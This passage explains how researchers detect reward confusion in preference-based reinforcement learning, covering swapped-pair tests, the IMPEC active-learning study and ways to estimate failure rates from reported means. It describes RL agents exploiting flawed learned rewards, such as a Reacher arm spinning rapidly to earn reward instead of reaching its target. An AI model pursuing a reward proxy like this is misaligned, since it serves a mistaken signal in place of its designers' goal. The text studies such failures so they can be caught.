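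Further tests used the version of the cube tasks in which the network receives the cubes' size, colour and position instead of images. Dropping the penalty on the remainder, along with the corresponding term in the other variant, reduced average accuracy on swapped pairs from 0.872 to 0.726 in the two-task setting. With reasons on only a quarter of the comparisons, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.783 on swapped Pick pairs, against 0.820 with all the reasons and 0.540 for a standard model. Adding comparisons without reasons helped much less. Increasing the number from 200 to 2,000 per task raised the standard two-task model's score from 0.573 to 0.693, while ReCouPLe-EC's rose from 0.733 to 0.913.

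All these scores are averages over three seeds, and Hwang and colleagues do not give the individual scores. Suppose a run fails when its swapped-pair accuracy is below 0.5. An average of 0.167 means that at least two seeds failed, because the three scores add up to only about 0.5. An average of 0.707 means that at most one seed failed, because the scores add up to about 2.12 and two failures would keep the sum below 2. The standard model's average of 0.540 is compatible with zero, one or two failures.

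### What swapped pairs miss

The test checks only the spurious feature that the experimenter thought of. It also measures only which feature adds more to the reward, so a reward can pass while still depending on the spurious one. In the cup example, a reward of 2.4 for the cup and 1.6 for the light ranks every swapped pair correctly. Suppose, though, that the robot has time for only one action, and that it succeeds 60 percent of the time with the cup and always with the switch. It will press the switch, because the expected reward is 1.6, compared with 1.44 for trying the cup.

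Another difficulty is that the test pairs usually come from rollouts that somebody has already collected, while the agent may end up somewhere quite different. Tien and colleagues measured the effect with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues devised. EPIC first removes differences that cannot change which behaviour is best. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions (single steps from one state to the next), and converts it to a distance:

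$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on those transitions, and 1 means they are opposites. In one comparison, a large reward network was 0.210 from the true reward on the kind of data it had trained on, and 0.707 on the states an agent visited while learning. The corresponding correlations are about 0.91 and 0. A smaller network was slightly further away on the training data, at 0.233, but closer on the agent's states, at 0.598, so anyone choosing between them by testing only on collected data would have chosen the wrong one.

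Hwang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.924 between reward accuracy under a shift and the success of the resulting agents. They take this as evidence that measuring this accuracy can reliably detect whether a reward follows the right feature. However, the result comes from their Meta-World experiments, where the shift was a new task rather than a swapped cue. A high correlation also doesn't establish how accurate a reward must be before an agent can safely train on it.

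### Scoring two agents under both rewards

In work released in 2022 and presented at ICLR in 2023, Tien and colleagues proposed a test that uses the agent's own behaviour. They first check that the learned reward has a low error on held-out comparisons, which rules out simple causes such as too little data. They then train one agent on the learned reward and another, the expert, on the true reward, and score each agent under both. They call the result reward misidentification when the learned reward has a low test error but the agent trained on it scores badly under the true reward. To rule out poor training of this agent, they also check that it scores higher than the expert under the learned reward.

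In the main experiments, a program labelled 52,326 comparisons, one for every possible pair of 324 rollouts. The agent trained on the learned reward and the expert each trained for a million steps. The results below are averages over three seeds, with the learned-reward agent's figure first and the expert's second.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Total learned reward | Total true reward | Success rate |
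|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 44.988 / 3.395 | −42.716 / −5.560 | 0.100 / 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.152 / 124.016 | −27.432 / 128.933 | 0.603 / 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 16.588 / 10.282 | −47.190 / 248.397 | 0.013 / 0.970 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.997 | 190.574 / 815.975 | 1236.655 / 3446.618 | 0.330 / 0.860 |

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm should bring its tip to a target. The agent trained on the learned reward instead folded the arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward could correctly rank a rollout that only folded the arm below one that reached the target. But fast states in the training data tended slightly to have a high true reward, and the network had learned a small positive weight on joint speed. Spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in the data, so even a small weight produced a large learned reward. Removing the features that had no effect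 on the true reward, including the joint speeds, improved performance drastically.

In Feeding, a robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Almost every rollout approached from in front of the face, and the network learned to reward reducing the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. If positions in front of the mouth count as positive, the two are equal there, but 10 centimetres behind the mouth the distance is 10 and the signed difference is −10. The learned reward is therefore right until the spoon reaches the mouth, but it keeps increasing as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

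The position of the spoon relative to the mouth affects the true reward, so it isn't a spurious feature, but the network used it incorrectly. Removing the irrelevant features didn't help in Feeding, and swapped pairs built around one of those features would have missed the error.

### How the comparison rules out an agent-training failure

Write $J$ for the true reward that an agent collects per episode on average, and $\hat J$ for the learned reward. Let $\pi$ be the agent trained on the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the expert. Tien and colleagues look for runs in which both of these hold:

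$$J(\pi) < J(\pi^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi^*)$$

If $\pi$ had behaved badly only because its training went wrong, some other behaviour, most likely the expert's, would have earned a higher learned reward. In Reacher, however, the expert's behaviour earned only 3.4 under the learned reward, while spinning earned 45. The learned reward therefore ranks the two agents in the wrong order, and a better training algorithm would not have replaced spinning with the expert's behaviour.

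The comparison shows that the learned reward contains a serious error and that the agent exploited it. It does not prove that the best possible behaviour under the learned reward is bad, because a third kind of behaviour might score above 45 and also reach the target.

HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, had the opposite result. The agent again did much worse than the expert by the true reward, so a return threshold could easily count the run as a failure. But the expert scored 816 on the learned reward and the agent only 191. Training had failed to find behaviour with a far higher learned reward, so Tien and colleagues attribute the poor result to the reinforcement learning. They expect that more careful tuning would produce a good agent. The comparison does not rule out a faulty learned reward, however, since a better-trained agent might find behaviour with an even higher learned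 reward than the expert's but a low true reward.

The agent and the expert can also nearly tie. With 7,140 comparisons instead of 52,326, the HalfCheetah agent scored 684 under the learned reward and the expert scored 676, which Tien and colleagues treat as about the same. An experimenter who wants to classify individual runs should decide in advance how large a difference has to be to count, for example by checking how much the totals vary between episodes.

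The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so it only makes sense to compare two agents' total rewards under the same learned reward. To count failures, the experimenter has to compare the agents separately for each seed, because one seed with very large totals can dominate an average. Episodes should also be the same length, because an arbitrary constant in the reward per step could favour whichever agent has longer episodes.

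### Controls with the true reward

The expert also serves as a check on the training algorithm. If an agent with the true reward fails too, it is not surprising that an agent with a learned reward fails. Bakshi and Bose went further and removed the agent's training. Their robot starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, tries many variations of its next actions in an exact simulator, and carries out an average of them weighted towards those with higher reward. Because the simulator is exact and there is no agent to train, the learned reward is the most likely cause if performance falls.

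Even so, they repeated the search with the true reward, and this control proved necessary. On HalfCheetah, a harder search reduced the true return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but raised it from 884 to 980 with the true reward, so the learned reward caused the drop. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return fell with both rewards, from 468 to 356 with the learned one and from 575 to 396 with the true one. The fault there was in the search, which looked only 20 steps ahead, while the robot often fell over later than that.

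The comparison under both rewards takes more work than applying a return threshold, but an experimenter can use the same reference agent for every seed of a task. The result still depends on how one particular agent turned out. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) warn in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward may appear to work for the agent trained alongside it but fail to train a new one from scratch.

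### A procedure for sorting runs

The experimenter can combine the three criteria to sort each run into reward confusion, another reward error, an agent-training failure or a success. Before starting, the experimenter trains the reference agent on the true reward, using the same algorithm and number of steps as the other agents. Its return determines the threshold. If even the reference agent performs badly, the task needs to be easier or the algorithm better tuned.

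1. **Test the learned reward on swapped pairs.** If its accuracy is clearly below 0.5, the run is a case of reward confusion. With 100 independent pairs, random guessing would score between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 percent of the time, so 0.4 is a reasonable cut-off. This verdict stands even if the agent has a high return, since the agent may simply not have found a way to exploit the reward.
2. **Measure the agent's true return.** If the reward was not clearly confused and the return is above the threshold, the run is a success.
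3. **Score the agent and the reference agent under the learned reward.** If the return was too low and the reference agent scores clearly higher, the run is an agent-training failure. A near-tie leaves the run unresolved.
4. **Make the spurious feature the same in both agents' rollouts and score them again.** This step is for runs in which the learned reward put the poor agent clearly ahead. If the agent loses its lead, the run is a case of reward confusion that the swapped pairs missed. If it keeps the lead, the learned reward has some other error.

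The last step is a counterfactual test, one of the techniques that Michaud and colleagues used to examine learned rewards. They caution that a reward may react to a change in its input without preventing an agent from succeeding. The procedure therefore checks whether the ranking of the two agents changes, and ignores smaller changes in score.

Luo and colleagues did something similar with images. They re-rendered each recording with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, then rescored it with Robometer. When they trained the robot on the new scores, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. This is good evidence that the movement of the wrong drawer had been earning the reward.

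The following runs are invented. They use the Empty task, where calm water is the spurious feature. The reference agent's return is 18, the threshold is 10, and there are 100 swapped pairs.

| Run | Swapped-pair accuracy | True return | Learned reward (agent / reference) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 1.2 | 9.4 / 6.1 | Reward confusion |
| B | 0.93 | 3.0 | 14.0 / 8.5 | Another reward error |
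| C | 0.97 | 4.1 | 2.3 / 11.7 | Agent-training failure |
| D | 0.95 | 17.6 | 10.8 / 11.0 | Success |

The swapped pairs are enough to classify run A as failed. Its learned reward was higher for calm water than for the goal in 94 of 100 pairs, and the agent usually stands still near its starting point.

In run B, the learned reward passes the swapped-pair test, but the agent's return is low. Poor training cannot be the whole explanation, because the learned reward also gives this agent a higher total than the reference agent. When the experimenter sets the water reading to "calm" throughout both agents' rollouts, the totals barely change, to 13.9 and 8.6, so the water is not responsible. In its rollouts, the agent paces back and forth beside the goal, because the learned reward is positive for every step spent near the goal, whether or not the agent enters it.

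Run C's return is similar to run B's but has a different cause. The reference agent would earn 11.7 under this learned reward, about five times what run C's agent earned. The sensible next step is to train another agent on the same reward before collecting more preferences.

Run D passes the swapped-pair test and clears the return threshold, so the experimenter does not need the other steps.

Runs A, B and C would all count as failures under a return threshold alone, giving a failure rate of 75 percent. Counting only reward confusion gives 25 percent, and counting every reward error gives 50 percent. Learning a better reward function might fix runs A and B, but run C would need better training of the agent.

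## Comparing algorithms by their failures: the IMPEC study

A designer with a fixed collection of rollouts can usually get labels for only a small share of the possible pairs. Chen and colleagues used their six tasks to test four ways of choosing which pairs to show the judge. The simplest, their baseline, draws all the pairs at random before training begins. The other three use active learning, which means they choose pairs while the reward network is still learning, so that earlier answers influence later choices. Chen and colleagues designed one of these three, IMPEC, to reduce reward confusion.

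### Choosing questions by uncertainty

An active learning algorithm needs a measure of what the network has yet to learn. An ordinary reward network has one set of weights, so it makes one prediction for each comparison. A Bayesian neural network instead represents a probability distribution over sets of weights, which Chen and colleagues approximate with ten sampled sets. Each set defines a complete reward function, from which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the judge's answer. When the ten predictions for a comparison disagree, the judge's answer will be evidence against some of the sets.

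The two active methods compared with IMPEC both use this kind of uncertainty. Pairwise information gain, which Bıyık and colleagues published in 2019, picks the pair whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. Volume removal, in its usual form, picks a pair for which either answer would eliminate a lot of the probability distribution.

The earlier cup example shows how the two can differ. Suppose there are only two sampled reward functions. One gives 4 to the cup and 0 to the light, and the other gives 0 to the cup and 4 to the light. Ignoring ties, they score three possible questions as follows.

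| Question (invented example) | Chance of first answer, cup reward | Chance of first answer, light reward | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and light, or neither? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 bits | 0.02 |
| Cup without light, or light without cup? | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.87 bits | 0.50 |
| Two rollouts with the same outcome? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The second question is the one worth asking because its answer would distinguish between the two reward functions, and information gain selects it. Volume removal gives the third question the same score as the second, although both reward functions assign each answer a 50% probability, so the answer would favour neither.

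Information gain can find comparisons on which the network is uncertain, but it can miss a mistake that all the sampled reward functions share. If they all favour the light, they also agree on the second question, and its information gain falls to zero. Random comparisons don't depend on the network's predictions, so it makes sense for an active method to include some.

### How IMPEC works

IMPEC spends part of its budget on random pairs and the rest on sorting selected rollouts into a ranked chain.

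1. **Label random pairs.** On Lava-Position, this step used 400 of the 600 comparisons.
2. **Fit the Bayesian reward network** to the labels collected so far.
3. **Choose a rollout.** From a list of candidates, IMPEC picks the one whose place in the chain would reveal most about the network's weights. The candidates all come from the random pairs in the first step, since IMPEC draws no further rollouts from the collection.
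4. **Insert it into the chain.** The judge compares the new rollout with rollouts already in the chain until its place is clear. Each of these answers also becomes a training label.
5. **Derive more labels by transitivity.** If the judge prefers A to B and B to C, IMPEC adds the label that A is better than C without asking.

Training lasts 20 epochs (passes through the data). IMPEC spreads its sorting questions evenly over the first 15 epochs and trains on the complete set of labels in the last five. The chain holds at most 30 rollouts.

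The third step needs a score for each candidate. Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights once the outcome is known. Computing this directly would mean refitting the network for every possible outcome of every candidate. Chen and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to rewrite it in terms of predictions that the sampled networks can already make:

$$I(x) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{y} P(y \mid C, \theta_i, x)\, \log \frac{M \, P(y \mid C, \theta_i, x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid C, \theta_j, x)}$$

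Here $x$ is the candidate rollout, $C$ is the current chain, and $y$ is an outcome of ranking $x$ against the chain. $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th sampled set of weights, and $M$ is the number of samples (10 in these experiments). The fraction compares one sample's probability for an outcome with the average over all samples. If every sample makes the same prediction, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the candidate scores 0. With two samples and a chain of one rollout, the formula gives the 0.87 bits in the table above.

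Sorting can produce many labels from few questions. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a related algorithm, LiRE, which inserts each new rollout into a sorted list by binary search. The judge compares the rollout with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and so on. Placing a rollout in a list of seven takes three questions and produces seven labels, four of them inferred from the order. Without ties, sorting 30 rollouts this way takes at most 119 questions and yields 435 labelled pairs.

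### What a derived label adds

A derived label adds no information about the ranking, because any learned reward that puts A above B and B above C already puts A above C. If derived labels help, it must be because they change the weight that existing information gets in training.

Consider three invented rollouts in which the intended and spurious features vary in strength. A scores 3 on the intended feature and 1 on the spurious one, B scores 2 on each, and C scores 1 and 3. The judge prefers A to B and B to C. A confused reward that weights the spurious feature 1 higher than the intended one ranks both pairs wrongly, each by a reward difference of 1. It ranks the derived pair, A against C, wrongly by 2. The loss is 2.13 on the derived pair and 1.31 on each of the others, and the derived pair's gradient on each weight is larger than that of the two original pairs combined (1.76 against 1.46).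 The derived label therefore makes it harder for training to keep this confused reward.

If the two features agree on every rollout in the chain, derived labels only repeat that agreement, so the effect requires rollouts like A and C. Selecting candidates by information gain may help add such rollouts to the chain if the sampled networks disagree about them.

Choi and colleagues give a related reason for using ranked lists. When each rollout appears in only one comparison, the network learns which of two rollouts is better but little about how much better. A list that ranks C above B and B above A also suggests that the gap between C and A is larger than the gap between C and B or between B and A. Choi and colleagues call this second-order preference information.

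Chen and colleagues examined the data that IMPEC and the baseline had each gathered on Lava-Position with a budget of 600 questions. They treated each rollout as a point and each labelled pair as a line between two points.

| Lava-Position data | IMPEC | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Different rollouts | 405 | 538 |
| Different labelled pairs | 791 | 594 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.0642 | 0.0013 |
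| Efficiency of the largest connected group | 0.19 | 0.11 |

If IMPEC's 400 random pairs were all different, its 200 sorting questions produced about 391 further labels, or nearly two per question. The clustering coefficient measures how often two rollouts that share a comparison partner also have a label between them. Efficiency is higher when fewer steps separate one rollout from another. Chen and colleagues suggest that these denser connections might help the network learn, but say they have no mature results linking the connections to performance.

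Sorting reduces the variety of rollouts. If one in ten rollouts had an unusual goal position, IMPEC's data contained about 40 of these exceptions and the baseline's about 54. IMPEC still had its clearest advantage on this task, so the number of exceptions in the data can't be the whole explanation.

### Results on the six tasks

Chen and colleagues ran each algorithm with five seeds per task and compared the final agents' true returns. All four algorithms did so badly on Go to Door that the task gives little evidence about which is best.

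Each p-value below is the probability of seeing an advantage over the baseline at least as large as the observed one if the algorithm were really no better than the baseline.

| Task | IMPEC | Volume removal | Pairwise information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava-Position | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Lava | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Empty | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Fetch | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
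| Go to Door | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Only one of the 18 p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If there were no real differences, 18 tests would still produce about one such result by chance. IMPEC's consistency is stronger evidence in its favor. All six of its p-values are below 0.5, which suggests that it had a higher average than the baseline on every task. An algorithm no better than the baseline would do this about once in 64 attempts.

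The other two active methods show no such pattern. Pairwise information gain had a p-value above 0.5 on four tasks and volume removal had one on a single task, which normally means that the algorithm averaged less than the baseline. Asking about uncertain pairs was evidently not enough to reliably outperform asking about random pairs.

IMPEC's p-values on the three water tasks were nearly identical, between 0.08 and 0.10. The obstacles in one of these tasks and the lava in another had no obvious effect on IMPEC's advantage, though five seeds would be too few to detect a modest effect.

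Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in return to how often each algorithm's learned reward optimises for the spurious goal, which they call the decisive factor in performance. This is plausible for tasks like Empty, where an agent that stops in the wrong place to calm the water earns almost nothing, so one failed seed out of five would lower the average considerably. However, the paper gives no failure counts for these five-seed runs, so the six-task results don't show whether IMPEC failed less often or its successful agents earned more.

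### The 25-seed ablation

The failure counts come from a separate ablation experiment, in which Chen and colleagues removed parts of IMPEC. They ran each version with 25 seeds and counted a run as failed if its average return was 10 or less. The p-values again compare each version with the baseline.

| Version | Failures out of 25 | Failure rate | Printed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IMPEC | 2 | 8% | 0.082 |
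| No derived preferences | 3 | 12% | 0.161 |
| No active learning | 4 | 16% | 0.267 |
| No derived preferences or ranking | 6 | 24% | 0.557 |
| Baseline | 6 | 24% | – |

The version without derived preferences or ranking still selects pairs by information gain, so it is the same as the pairwise algorithm of Bıyık and colleagues. It failed exactly as often as random selection, which fits the six-task results. Because this version needs a Bayesian reward network to calculate information gain, its failure rate also suggests that such a network does not prevent confusion by itself.

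Adding the chain back without derived labels reduced the failures from six to three. This version still trains on the comparisons that the judge makes during sorting, so the choice of comparisons may matter even when IMPEC derives no further labels from them. Sorting may help because it compares each selected rollout with several others. An unusual rollout that exposes the spurious feature then influences several labels, rather than the one it would usually influence under random pairing.

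The derived labels made the smallest difference, reducing the count by one run, from three to two. Active selection appeared to matter slightly more, since the count rose to four when IMPEC picked its candidates at random. At face value, the chain matters most, and information gain is useful mainly for deciding what to put in it.

These counts are too small to support that ranking of the components confidently. If one more IMPEC run and two fewer baseline runs had failed, the comparison would have been three failures against four. None of the p-values is below 0.05. They also come from tests of each version against the baseline, but a component's value depends on the difference between full IMPEC and the version without that component. Chen and colleagues report no test of those differences.

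With five seeds, IMPEC's p-values on the water tasks were between 0.08 and 0.10. If an advantage of the same size had held over 25 seeds, the p-value should have dropped to about 0.002. If the 25-seed ablation used one of those tasks and the same kind of test, its p-value of 0.082 implies an advantage less than half as large as the five-seed runs suggested.

The text does not name the ablation's task, so this can't be settled. Go to Door is unlikely, because every run there would fall below the threshold, but several other tasks remain possible. The text doesn't name the statistical test either. The p-value of 0.557 for two groups with six failures each suggests that the test compared returns, since a simple one-sided comparison of two equal proportions would give 0.5.

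Chen and colleagues also don't say what changed from one seed to the next. If all 25 runs used the same collection of rollouts, the failure rates apply to that collection, and a different one with more exceptions might produce fewer failures under every version. If each seed generated a new collection, the rates include that variation. In that case, giving IMPEC and the baseline the same 25 collections would show whether IMPEC succeeded on the ones where the baseline failed.

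Under the return threshold, poor agent training can also count as a failure. IMPEC's two failures might both come from confused rewards, or one might come from an agent that never learned to use a good reward. Testing the 25 learned rewards on swapped pairs would have distinguished these cases with little extra work.

### Giving the baseline more data

If random sampling fails because it finds too few informative pairs, more pairs should help. In the data-scaling test mentioned earlier, some baseline runs still failed with 900 comparisons, and the spread between seeds didn't match IMPEC's until 1,500 comparisons.

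Chen and colleagues describe these budgets as 6 and 10 times IMPEC's data. They base these multiples on IMPEC's 150 preference pairs, but report that IMPEC also used 300 queries. Measured by queries, which a designer has to get answered, the baseline had 3 times IMPEC's budget when it still failed and 5 times when its spread matched IMPEC's. The saving is still substantial, but half of what the reported multiples suggest.

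The test also doesn't show that the two algorithms have the same failure rate at 1,500 comparisons, because Chen and colleagues compare the spread of returns. IMPEC failed on 2 of 25 seeds in the ablation, and a baseline with a similar spread might also fail occasionally.

Extra data can help here because some of the rollouts contradict the spurious feature. In the cube experiments by Hwang and colleagues, where colour predicted every preference within a task, ordinary reward models soon stopped improving with more comparisons. Tien and colleagues found misleading learned rewards even with 52,326 comparisons. Five times as many random pairs may therefore not replace an algorithm like IMPEC on another task.

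An algorithm could also choose when to ask the judge to explain a preference. Hwang and colleagues propose, as future work, active learning that asks for a reason only where it would reveal most about the cause of the preference. This could help when every rollout in the collection fits both goals, a case IMPEC cannot handle because no choice of pairs would separate the goals.

### Mistakes in the labels

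All these results come from a simulated judge that almost never makes a mistake. The settings list a temperature of 0.1, and if this applies to the judge in the usual way, a rollout better by 1 point loses only about one comparison in 22,000. People are much less reliable, and their mistakes could do more damage in a ranked chain than in a set of random pairs.

Suppose IMPEC inserts a rollout into a chain of 15 by binary search. The new rollout is better than all the others, but the judge wrongly marks it as worse than the middle one, the eighth. The search then continues in the lower half, where correct answers place the rollout just below the eighth. Its labels against the top eight are all wrong, one because the judge made a mistake and seven because IMPEC derived them from that mistake. With random pairs, the same mistake would have produced one wrong label.

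Choi and colleagues' results suggest that this problem may be manageable. LiRE assumes transitivity too, yet they report that it remained robust when they added noise to the labels and that it worked with preferences from real people. It outperformed earlier methods on most of their simulated robot tasks, using data sets they built so that an agent could not do well with a wrong reward. LiRE can also limit the number of questions it asks for one list and start another, which increases the variety of rollouts.

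This is the closest independent evidence for IMPEC's approach. LiRE selects its rollouts at random, so it most resembles the ablation's version without active learning, which had four failures. However, Choi and colleagues did not plant a spurious feature or count failed seeds. Their study supports using ranked lists to get more from limited comparisons, but doesn't test whether the lists reduce reward confusion.

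As of October 2026, there appears to be no replication of the IMPEC experiments, public code, or longer version of the paper. The published version appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on Bayesian decision-making and uncertainty. The preprint's abstract says the method can "significantly" reduce reward confusion, while the workshop abstract says only that it can reduce it. The more modest wording better fits a difference of four failures in 25 runs.

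## What the failure rate shows that mean return does not

For their six-task comparison, Chen and colleagues report only the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds. If runs either succeed or fail, with little in between, a reader can estimate the number of failures from these two figures.

### Two outcomes behind one average

Suppose a share $f$ of an algorithm's runs fails. Let $S$ be the average return of the successful runs and $F$ the average return of the failed ones. The mean return $M$ is then

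$$M = (1-f)\,S + f\,F$$

This is true of any set of runs. It becomes useful if returns vary little within each group, because the spread between seeds then comes almost entirely from the gap between $S$ and $F$. With $n$ seeds and $k$ failures, the sample standard deviation $s$ is approximately

$$s \approx (S-F)\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}}$$

For five seeds, the square root is 0.45 if one or four runs fail and 0.55 if two or three fail. The standard deviation is largest when about half the runs fail and shrinks again when most of them do. A small standard deviation can therefore mean that nearly every run succeeded or that nearly every run failed. On Go to Door, for instance, the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.31 around a mean of 1.58.

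The mean return may also not match any actual run. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. The agents used DQN, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Their mean return was about −425, but most scored around −450 and a smaller group scored around −250. If these were the only two outcomes, one agent in eight would be in the better group.

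The failure rate can be calculated from the mean if $S$ and $F$ are known, since $f = (S-M)/(S-F)$. If $S$ and $F$ are unknown, a mean of 9 could come from agents that all return 9 or from an even split between 0 and 18. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also warns that different distributions of returns can have the same mean, and it plots the returns of 100 runs per algorithm. Q-learning's runs formed two clusters on Mountain Car, while the runs of another algorithm, QRC, stayed close together on every task.

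With few seeds, the mean may describe only one of the groups. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated DQN's returns on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, from 250 runs and found a long tail of poor returns at one learning rate. Three seeds would most likely all have fallen in the good group, so their mean would have hidden the instability.

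### Working backwards on the Empty task

The Empty task suits this calculation because its reward is positive at the goal and zero everywhere else, so an agent that stops in the wrong place gets a return of about 0. Chen and colleagues do not report returns for individual seeds, so the last column below is a reconstruction that assumes the published spreads are sample standard deviations.

| Algorithm on Empty | Published mean ± standard deviation | Five runs that would fit (reconstruction) |
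|---|---|---|
| IMPEC | 18.13 ± 2.15 | Five successes near 18.1 |
| Volume removal | 14.66 ± 8.41 | One failure near 0, four successes near 18.3 |
| Baseline | 12.90 ± 8.20 | One run near 0, one near 9.6, three near 18.3 |
| Pairwise information gain | 7.33 ± 9.98 | Three failures near 0, two successes near 18.3 |

Information gain's five runs had a mean return of 7.33, for a total of 36.65. If three of them returned 0, the other two averaged 18.3, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 10.04, close to the published 9.98. Two failures fit much worse, because the other three runs would average 12.2 and the gap between the two groups would produce a standard deviation of only 6.7.

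For volume removal, one failure at 0 means the other four runs averaged 18.3. That gap alone gives a standard deviation of 8.2. Variation among the four successes would explain the rest of the published standard deviation if theirs was about 2.2, almost exactly that of IMPEC's five runs. The two means are also consistent, since four successes should give twice the mean of two equally good ones, and 14.66 is exactly twice 7.33.

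IMPEC almost certainly had no failures on this task. No number in a set of five can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the mean, so the worst of IMPEC's five runs returned at least 14.2. On this reading, IMPEC, volume removal and information gain were about equally good when they succeeded, and differed in how often they failed.

The baseline's results split less cleanly into failures at 0 and equal successes. One failure would give a standard deviation of 7.2, which is too small, and two would give 11.8, which is too large. The runs in the table have the right mean and a standard deviation of 8.1, but two failures averaging 3.9 and three successes near 18.9 would also fit, as would one failure and four uneven successes. We can't tell from the published figures whether the baseline failed once or twice, and at least one of its agents probably scored somewhere between failure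 and full success.

Dynamic Obstacles shows a similar pattern with lower returns. The baseline's mean return of 7.17 ± 6.56 fits two failures near 0 and three successes near 12. Information gain's 5.34 ± 6.75 fits three failures near 0.4 and two successes near 12.7. IMPEC averaged 11.78.

These reconstructions support Chen and colleagues' claim that the differences in mean return on these tasks come from how many runs failed, but they don't show whether runs failed because of reward confusion or poor agent training. The reconstructions also depend on how Chen and colleagues computed the standard deviation. If they divided by five instead of four, the returns of successful runs must have varied much more for volume removal and information gain than for IMPEC.

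### A few failed runs can cause most of the variance

The same pattern occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of five high-variance tasks. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 episodes, and most of those never did. The other runs varied relatively little. In a set of ten seeds, the mean return was 769 and the standard deviation was 350, which would fit eight runs near 935 and two near 105.

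Bjorck and colleagues examined individual failed runs and traced the failures to network outputs so large that the actions stayed at their limits, where the training signal almost vanishes. Pairs of runs that shared their starting weights and first experiences had almost uncorrelated scores, so bad starting weights were not the cause. A combination of fixes cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three and also raised average reward.

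These agents trained on the true reward, so a designer could recognise a failed run by its low score and train another. A designer who trains an agent on a confused learned reward may get no such warning, as with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' Reacher experiment. If the designer trains one agent and can't tell whether its reward is confused, the rate of reward confusion is the probability that the agent was trained towards the wrong goal. The failure rate therefore matters more in preference-based reinforcement learning than in settings where the designer can use the true reward to select a good run.

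### What other summaries do to failures

Researchers often replace the mean with a summary that is less sensitive to extreme runs. The table shows the effect on 25 invented runs, in which every success returns 18 and every failure returns 0. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs, here six at each end. The last column gives the mean of the worst five runs.

| Failures out of 25 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Average of worst fifth |
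|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

The median does not change until more than half the runs fail, and then it drops to 0. With 25 runs, the interquartile mean begins to fall at the seventh failure. In the IMPEC ablation, the baseline failed on 6 of 25 seeds and IMPEC on 2, so if their successful runs were equally good, their interquartile means would be the same.

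Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean for a different purpose: summarising results on many tasks with only a few runs each. In that setting, one very high score can dominate the mean, and the median can stay the same even if scores on almost half the tasks are zero. Their version pools the runs of all tasks before trimming, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

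Patterson and colleagues agree that the statistic makes sense across a collection of tasks when some are trivial and others nearly impossible. They object to using it on a single task to get by with fewer runs, because the runs it removes may be the algorithm's failures. In their experiments, DQN occasionally failed catastrophically on nearly every task. Some of its Lunar Lander agents flew away, and some agents in Cliff World got stuck in a corner in every episode.

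Recent papers use the interquartile mean both across tasks and within each task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) pools runs across Atari games and justifies using it by noting that a few runs reach unusually high scores. This is a reason to discard the highest quarter of runs, but the interquartile mean also discards the lowest quarter. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to the seeds of each task separately, so the worst quarter of seeds on each task does not affect the reported result.

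Shin and colleagues used it in offline preference-based learning with only three seeds. Their formula gives the best and worst runs a quarter of the weight of the middle one:

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{0.25R_1 + R_2 + 0.25R_3}{1.5}$$

Here $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ are the three returns in increasing order. If one seed fails with a return of 0 and the other two succeed with returns of 18, the mean is 12 but the interquartile mean is 15, because the failed seed gets a weight of one sixth instead of one third.

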